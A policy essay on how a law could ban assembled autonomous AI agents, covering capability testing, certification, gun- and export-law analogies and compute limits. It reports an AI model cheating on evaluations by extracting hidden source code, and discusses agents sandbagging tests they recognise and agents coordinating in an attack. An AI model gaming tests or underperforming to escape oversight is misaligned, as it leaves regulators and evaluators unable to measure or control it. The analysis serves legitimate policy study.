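In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
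| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

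A law banning any agent with a horizon above 40 hours, one working week, would have allowed Sol under METR's standard method and banned it under the other two. With the cheating attempts discarded, the confidence interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the strict score puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. A limit between Sol's strict score and Mythos's score would therefore have banned Mythos and allowed Sol, unless the law counted cheating as success.

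None of the three methods is clearly right for a ban. Counting cheating as failure shows whether the agent can do the work as instructed, but it lowers the agent's score each time the agent cheats, so an assembler could bring an agent under the limit by not trying to stop it from cheating. Counting cheating as success gives credit for shortcuts that may not exist outside the test. But legislators might also worry about an agent's ability to get into hidden files, so it would probably be best to test for that separately.

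The figures would be uncertain even without cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A legal limit of three hours would have fallen inside that range.

### Difficulties in testing, and some replies

Test results depend on the tester's software and effort, as GPT-6 Astra's scores in two scaffolds showed. A government laboratory could therefore miss capabilities that a determined builder would get from the same models.

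Officials could add a safety margin. If they thought a skilled builder might lengthen an agent's horizon fivefold, they could enforce a limit of 40 hours by banning any agent that reached 8 hours in their own tests. This would also ban agents that nobody could extend to 40 hours. Choosing the margin would also be hard, since Sol's highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 20.

A less rigid law could presume that an agent above 8 hours was prohibited unless the assembler showed that it could not reach 40 hours. But the assembler would find it hard to show that no future scaffold will raise it to that level. And in an American criminal trial the prosecution must prove every element of the offence, so a presumption that the assembler has to disprove fits a licensing system better than a criminal ban.

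An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. The builder of an assembled agent could instruct the planner to do badly at anything that looks like a test. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Testers can disguise tests as ordinary work, check logs from real use, and read the model's private reasoning. METR could read Sol's reasoning because OpenAI gave it access. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A legal tester would need the power to demand access. For the five-model agent, it might need access from five suppliers and the firm that linked their models.

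An assembly can also change faster than anyone can test it. If each of five suppliers updates its model once a month, the agent changes sixty times a year, even if its owner never edits the scaffold. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would partly address this. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, with evidence that it operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify the agent with specific models, prompts and tools in a specific environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though minor updates might go through faster.

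An honest firm could comply by freezing the versions it uses and having each new combination tested before release. Compliance would be harder with an agent that writes its own tools or finds new models online, because it could change its certified configuration while running. The certificate would probably have to forbid such changes.

The hardest problem is that if the law forbids building certain agents, a test of the finished agent comes after the offence. A legislature could instead let a firm assemble an agent in a closed environment, have it tested there, and release it only if it passed. Feng and colleagues accept that carefully developing a level 5 agent may be justified in such an environment. But people who fear that an agent might escape would not accept a rule that lets prohibited agents exist in laboratories.

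The law could also require the assembler to show that an agent complies. The offence would then be operating an agent without a certificate, which is much easier to prove than a horizon of more than 40 hours. However, every business that linked two models would have to work out whether it needed a certificate, and the law would still not cover companies that sold all the parts but left the assembly to their customers.

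### A "readily assembled" test

To cover the parts before anyone puts them together, a legislature could adapt the ready-conversion test in gun law. A draft might read:

> A model, a scaffold or a set of components counts as a prohibited agent if a person can readily assemble it into one, alone or with other available parts. The regulator shall consider how much time, skill, equipment and money the assembly takes, and whether the other parts are easy to get.

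In the five-model case, suppose the firm needed two months to write and adjust its scaffold, and somebody later published a copy online. All the figures here are invented.

| Factor | The firm's first assembly | A copy after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months | An afternoon |
| Skill | Three experienced engineers | One person who can follow instructions |
| Equipment | Ordinary computers, because the suppliers run the models | The same |
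| Other parts | Models on sale, but no suitable scaffold | Models on sale and a free scaffold |
| Expense | $200,000, mostly wages and trial runs | A few hundred dollars in fees |

Before publication, a regulator might well decide that the models could not be readily assembled into a prohibited agent. Afterwards they clearly could be, even though the five companies that made them had changed nothing and might not know about the scaffold. ATF avoids part of this problem by considering only the tools and instructions that a seller provides with an unfinished receiver. If the AI test had the same limit, model companies would not be responsible for a stranger's software. But a company could then sell a model without the scaffold and tell customers to search for one.

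It is also harder to tell when assembly is finished. ATF could show that its mechanic had made a working pistol. Someone who assembled five models would still have to run a capability test to find out whether the result was prohibited, so the uncertainty about scaffolds and scoring would return. The test has no benchmark like the starter gun, which the U.S. Supreme Court used to judge the kit. A legislature could create one by naming a set of models and a published scaffold, and covering any components that were at least as easy to turn into a prohibited agent, but it would have to update the example regularly.

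The draft also doesn't identify a key part equivalent to a gun's frame. If competitors could replace each of the five models, none of the five is essential. The regulator could read the draft as prohibiting all five models and their competitors, or as prohibiting only the complete set. The narrower reading would do less damage to trade, but nobody sold the complete set in this case.

### The ordinary products it would cover

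The draft becomes broader as permitted models improve. If no combination of them could produce a prohibited agent, it would cover nothing. Suppose instead that five good models and a planner were enough. The test could then cover many everyday products:

- a coding assistant that asks before it runs each command, if the user can turn the questions off in the settings;
- a research assistant that divides a question into tasks, searches the web and asks its user to approve the plan;
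- a customer-service system that already has several models, a memory and a planner, and needs only new instructions and more tools;
- a general-purpose model that anyone can download and connect to a free scaffold;
- office software that passes the output of one program to another, which contains no AI but could link the models.

A broad test is easier to accept in gun law because the law doesn't ban the kits. A company whose kit counts as a firearm can still sell it with a serial number and a background check. ATF also told hobbyists that the 2022 rule didn't stop them from making their own guns with commercial parts or 3D printers. Under a ban on assembled agents, a company whose coding assistant met the test would have to redesign or withdraw it.

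The legislature could exempt general-purpose components, much as the gun rule excludes raw castings and blocks of metal. That would protect office software and most general-purpose models. But the five models in the example are general-purpose too, so their suppliers would be exempt, while the maker of a coding assistant with a built-in planner might not be.

### Fair notice

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. Critics objected that the word "readily" made the gun rule too vague. ATF replied that courts had repeatedly upheld the same word in the definition of a machine gun, citing a 1973 decision from Connecticut. Judge O'Connor still found the rule unconstitutionally vague in August 2026. Justice Kavanaugh had already suggested in *VanDerStok* that someone charged over a missing background check might have a fair-notice defence if they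 did not know the sale was illegal.

The builder of an AI agent would have a stronger complaint than a company that sells gun kits, which can give a kit to a novice with a drill and time the work. The AI builder might pay for an expensive evaluation and still not know whether the agent was legal, since METR could not get a robust figure for Sol even with OpenAI's help. A law that set a limit of 40 hours without specifying the tasks, the scaffold and the scoring could probably be challenged on this ground.

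If the regulator published every detail of the test, builders could tell whether their agents were banned, but evaders could design an agent to fail it and so escape the ban. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on test questions to raise their scores. Under a ban, companies would have a reason to train their agents to score badly. The regulator could publish the method and the scoring rules but keep the questions secret.

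Builders could also ask for a ruling in advance, as gun makers can. Justice Sotomayor suggested that a gun maker who chose not to ask might look like a wilful offender. But a ruling on an AI agent might be out of date as soon as a supplier updated its model.

### Courts and agencies after *Loper Bright*

Congress might prefer to write a general phrase and leave the regulator to work out what it means, but this has been riskier since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer to the agency simply because a statute is ambiguous.

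If Congress banned AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", the wording in the press release for the Sanders and Casar bill, a regulator might interpret that as a horizon above 40 hours. A court would then ask whether this was the best reading of the statute, however sensible it was as policy. ATF lost the bump stock case, *Cargill*, because the Court read the statute differently.

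The regulator's view could still carry some weight. In *VanDerStok*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated ATF's long practice of regulating some unfinished frames as evidence of what the Gun Control Act meant. A new AI regulator would have no such history. It might benefit more from the Court's reason for upholding the gun rule, which was that the rule plainly covered at least some products lawfully. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Update on VanDerStok “Deference”* calls this approach "super-deference", argues that it cannot be reconciled with *Loper Bright*, and reports that government lawyers are trying to use it in other cases. If they succeed, an AI rule could survive a general challenge as long as it clearly covered one prohibited agent. Individual companies could still argue that it did not cover theirs.

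Congress could reduce the risk by expressly authorizing the regulator in the statute to set the threshold and the testing method within certain limits. *Loper Bright* allows such express delegation, and courts would then mainly check that the regulator had stayed within those limits. The delegation would have to cover scoring as well as the number of hours, because a 40-hour limit alone does not determine whether an agent like GPT-5.6 Sol is legal.

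## Which of the legal techniques transfer to assembled AI?

A capability test can classify a finished agent, but a ban also needs a way to keep people from assembling one. The techniques of gun, drug and export law prevented assembly only under certain conditions, and AI models meet few of them.

### What made the techniques work

A part is easiest to control when it has few lawful uses. Pistol switches have none, and designer precursors have almost none. Sales controls also need a seller who sees the buyer, as a gun dealer does, and inspectors need a physical object in a known place. Controls on listed parts work only if producers can't quickly switch to substitutes. Cocaine producers seem to have had few replacements for the permanganates, while amphetamine producers had many for each listed precursor. A rule about purpose needs somebody who knows the purpose, such as the furnace maker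 that told the US government about Iraq's order.

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights file can copy it at almost no cost, so seizing one copy leaves the others in use. A developer that has released a model openly can take down the download page but can't recall the copies. Most people who use the model have lawful reasons, such as writing letters or fixing software. Once somebody has published a scaffold, connecting it to a model may take minutes, which leaves inspectors almost no time to find the parts before someone assembles them into an agent.

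Computing power is easier to control. Even a copied model has to run on chips, and a system that runs thousands of copies at once needs many of them. Few companies make the best chips, and companies that rent them out meter their use for billing.

| Condition | Model anyone can download | Model its supplier runs | Large quantity of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few lawful uses | No | No | No, but few customers need so many |
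| Seller sees the buyer | No | Yes, and usually the requests too | Yes, unless the buyer uses a front company |
| Physical point of inspection | No | The supplier's computers | The data centre |
| Slow substitution | No | No, while rivals sell similar models | Yes, while few factories can make them |
| Someone knows the purpose | Perhaps only the builder | The supplier may see part of it | The provider may know only the customer's name |

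### Controlling a key part

Every assembled agent needs at least one model, so the model's weights are the obvious counterpart of a gun's frame. The United States briefly adopted a control on weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip imports, also created an export classification for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department formally removed the classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

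Controlling weights makes sense for the most powerful models, because only a few companies have them and those companies have their own reasons to guard the files. It does little about capped models, which the law deliberately permits and which competitors can replace. Treating the scaffold as the key part works no better, since a competent programmer can rewrite it.

A chip is more like a firearm frame because it is a physical object that is hard to make and can carry an identifier. Congress may soon require something like a serial number. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said that every chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing its destination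 country.

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues against the bills. He writes that after Congress put commercial satellites under weapons-export rules in 1998, foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Even if those figures are right, they don't show that export controls caused the increase, because Chinese officials have also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products.

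Chips can serve as a key part for large systems until other countries can make enough good ones. Chip controls are of little use against a single assembled agent, which may run on one server.

### Redesigning the host product

California tried to stop illegal pistol switches by making manufacturers redesign the pistols that accept them. Lawmakers could similarly require AI suppliers to make their models hard to use in a prohibited agent. A supplier might limit how many steps its model takes without a person's approval, or suspend accounts that run many copies of the model around the clock.

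This could work better than Maryland's pistol law when suppliers run the models themselves, because they can change a model for every customer overnight. The Maryland law lets people keep the pistols they already own.

But California's redesign rule could name a trigger bar because a pistol can work without that part. A model is useful in a prohibited agent because it follows instructions, writes plans and uses tools, and customers pay for those same abilities. A planner can also divide a forbidden job into requests that each look harmless. Someone who has downloaded a model can train the restrictions out of it or keep an older version. A redesign rule is worth having for models that suppliers run, but a determined evader would choose a downloadable model instead.

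### Possessing a combination of parts

The federal definition of a machine gun covers a complete set of parts under one person's control, even if the parts came from unconnected shops. An equivalent AI law would cover the firm that bought five models, and police could act before it finished the agent.

The machine gun clause is tolerable because few people own such a set of parts by accident. A student with two downloaded models and a free scaffold might own the AI equivalent, as might almost any software company. It is also unclear what possessing a rented model means, since the customer has only a password to a model whose weights stay with the supplier. If being able to send requests counts as control, anyone who can buy access would control every model on sale.

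A general offence of possessing AI parts would cover far too many people. A legislature could limit it to people who also have a large amount of computing power, but it would then be relying on the computing power to separate suspicious sets of parts from ordinary ones, and might as well regulate computing power directly.

### Banning a whole family

The AI counterpart of a chemical family is a model and its descendants, including versions that others have fine-tuned or distilled from it. A popular model may have thousands of descendants, so one rule for the whole family could save a regulator a lot of work. Aguirre's caps and the unamended New York bill both count some descendants this way.

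Chemists can identify a molecule's family from a sample, but examining a model's weights may not reveal which other models helped to train it. More importantly, two models with no common ancestor can do the same job. An evader could therefore switch to another family, as opioid suppliers may have done when they moved from fentanyl variants to nitazenes.

A family-wide rule for AI models would also burden lawful users much more. Few European businesses use designer precursors, while a popular model family may have many thousands of business users. The rule could stop a developer from slightly altering a banned model and selling it again, but it wouldn't do much to stop people from assembling agents out of permitted models.

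### Banning a purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, almost any toxic chemical becomes a weapon if someone holds it for a prohibited purpose. A comparable AI law might forbid combining models to attack power grids or hospitals. It would cover scaffolds that nobody has invented yet, without affecting coding assistants. Inspectors could also borrow the Convention's test of whether "types and quantities" are consistent with a permitted purpose. For example, they could ask a company why it rented 50,000 chips for a small customer-service system.

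The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, which restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres serving certain customers, contains a small purpose test of this kind. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exception for computing power used only in "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. The exporter must report the arrangement, and systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exception will be hard to police because a customer could later use the same chips to train a language model.

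A purpose ban doesn't fit a general agent well, because the builder may only want to run a profitable business, while lawmakers who want to prohibit the agent are concerned with what it can do. Purpose bans could therefore transfer to harmful uses of assembled AI, but they would not ban autonomous general AI itself.

### Catch-all clauses and AI training

Export officials have already applied catch-all clauses to AI. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, described three activities that may require a licence. They concern companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China:

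- supplying controlled chips to a cloud provider that will train AI models for such a company;
- transferring chips that are already in a data centre, or changing their use, so that they train models for such a company;
- as an American, providing any support or service that may help with the training.

In each case, the party must know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, even if the company had not broken the export rules.

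The statement was guidance, not a new regulation, but Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused* argues that it gave exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. An exporter can hardly claim to be unaware of a risk that the government has publicly described.

A similar clause for assembled agents would require a supplier to seek permission when it knew, or officials had told it, that a customer was building a prohibited agent. The power to notify suppliers would transfer particularly well. If officials found the firm with five models, they could write to all five suppliers on the same day, and any supplier that ran its own model could cut the firm off.

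But officials would have to discover the firm first, and each supplier would see only part of the work. Notifying the developer of a downloaded model would achieve nothing. It is also harder to know that an agent is prohibited than that a customer works for an army, because even the builder may not find out until someone tests the agent. The clause would be useful against a customer that officials had already identified, if that customer relied on rented models or chips.

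### Customer checks by cloud firms

Officials are more likely to find such a customer if the companies that rent out chips know who uses them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that these companies should protect AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. It acknowledges that such checks could threaten customers' privacy and confidentiality.

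In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to run checks on their customers, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) describes. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

The Remote Access Security Act has not become law either. It had not passed the Senate by 17 November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a research brief that supports the idea, says the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

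The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on chip sales, published in the Federal Register, requires a Chinese company that buys licensed chips to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The rule therefore relies on Chinese companies to enforce American policy against other Chinese companies.

The November 2026 rule, in force since the 19th, goes further. A supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives companies from China or the other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the supplier must obtain evidence of the data centre's own customer checks, including checks on who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes the supplier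 knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

Under the old catch-all clauses, a supplier had to ask questions only if it saw a warning sign. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers access by a customer from a permitted country if the customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

Chips already in a data centre can also need authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Such a rule is useful for assembled AI because the dangerous step may come long after the sale of the parts.

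The checks depend on the provider's honesty. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If the suspicion is correct, a customer list from Megaspeed would have been of little use as a check.

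The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale points out that it departs from BIS's earlier advice on rented computing power. BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed the extra authority. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not defer to BIS on whether it already had that authority. The government's best reply is probably that the rule applies to the sale or transfer of chips, which the statute covers. That is less convincing when a data centre accepts a new customer and no chip moves.

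BIS also argues that a 2023 export rule always covered chips for data centres that mainly serve a Chinese company. Holland & Knight reports that BIS expects companies that read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations. Many had relied on official advice, so they would have a stronger complaint about a lack of fair notice than most gun makers.

The greatest limitation of these checks for assembled AI is that they depend on where a customer comes from and who owns it. They don't cover data centres in the United States, and a French or American firm that linked five models would not trigger them anywhere. A government could extend the checks to large customers of every nationality and require those customers to describe what they are building. This is feasible for a few hundred of them, but it would be intrusive and probably useless for the millions of people who rent a chip for an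 afternoon.

### Limiting total computing power

The November rule corrects a mistake in the computer controls of the 1990s, which rated machines individually, so buyers could get around them by linking several. The new rule counts the total computing power a data centre provides to all the companies the rule covers. It also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", separate sites that share work as a unified whole. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. In the combination formula, the government now counts *n* × *c* instead of *c*, the capacity of each part.

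National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the threshold. By Aguirre's rough conversion, those chips would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than forty years to reach his own cap of 10²⁷. So a limit of this size would prevent the largest training runs.

It would do much less to stop people from running models that already exist. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, to run on one chip with as much memory as an H100. If each model in a five-model agent needs one such chip, a customer could run about 150 copies of the agent without passing the threshold. A government would have to restrict access to just five chips to prevent even one copy, and many servers contain more than that.

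Whether a limit on computing power works depends on how many agents the harm requires. If it takes thousands working at once, a provider can see the demand and refuse it, but no tolerable limit will stop harm that a single agent can cause.

A customer could also spread the work across data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power that customers from the listed countries use. This suits an assembled agent, which, unlike a large training run, does not need closely connected chips. Five data centres that each run one model for the same customer may not count as "linked", since they need not share resources or balance workloads. A shared register of large customers would help, but like the electronic logs of cold-medicine sales, it would miss groups of customers who each stayed under the limit.

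Despite these gaps, a limit on total computing power is the technique most likely to transfer. It works for large systems without requiring the government to decide which models are parts of a prohibited agent.

### When nobody intended the assembly

Knowledge tests depend on somebody having chosen to build the prohibited thing, but the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe could form without that choice. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in a test had joined an attack. If agents can organise themselves on that scale, prosecutors may find no email or planning document that shows a person's intent.

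One response is to require less than knowledge. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers remote access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that negligence about whether someone is using an item remotely would meet the definition. An AI law could similarly make a company responsible for a network it should have noticed. But courts would need to know what a careful operator looks for. Tomašev and colleagues propose problem-solving beyond any single member's ability as a warning sign, though this may be visible only to someone who can see the whole network.

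A second response is to create a duty that begins when the operator learns what has happened. The November rule does something similar by requiring a data centre to seek authorisation before it starts providing restricted access, even if another company imported the chips. The law could require the operator of an AI agent to report a prohibited network and disconnect the agent from it. This would be fair to someone who had never intended to join, and it would warn other operators.

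Lawmakers could also treat an operator as knowing whatever its agents log, much as export guidance treats a company as knowing what its employees know. However, an operator may run thousands of agents whose logs nobody reads, and such a rule would tempt companies to keep fewer logs. The law would also have to require companies to keep logs and, as export rules do, forbid them from avoiding awkward information.

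These duties would work best when a single operator runs many agents. If a thousand operators each run one, each may reasonably fail to notice, and disconnecting one would probably make little difference. Another remedy, civil liability for the people who assemble agents, has the same difficulty when nobody can identify an assembler.

### Do the analogies mislead?

Some critics think weapons are the wrong starting point for thinking about AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, and argues that harm depends largely on how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controls on AI's spread would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They would put more effort into making society resilient, for example by improving computer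 security.

If they are right, comparing a model with a gun kit assumes too much. A kit has essentially one use, while a model has thousands, so its potential for harm is a weaker reason to restrict it by law. A better comparison may be a digital file for printing a gun, which has been hard to control under gun law.

Supporters of controls can reply by asking whether the conditions that made a technique work are present, without claiming that models resemble guns. For downloaded models, most of those conditions are absent. For computing power, supporters hardly need an analogy, because the 1990s rules applied to computers and the November 2026 rule applies to the chips that run AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* likewise bases its proposals on what cloud companies can see and do. Electricity, which critics use as a comparison, also reaches customers through companies that meter it.

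The critics are therefore more persuasive about models than about data centres. The dispute over analogies reflects a disagreement about whether an autonomous general agent is dangerous whoever runs it. If the danger comes mainly from particular users, purpose bans and better defences might be enough. But if a well-meaning owner could lose control of the agent, a purpose ban would not help, and a government would need some way to limit the agent itself or the computing power it runs on.
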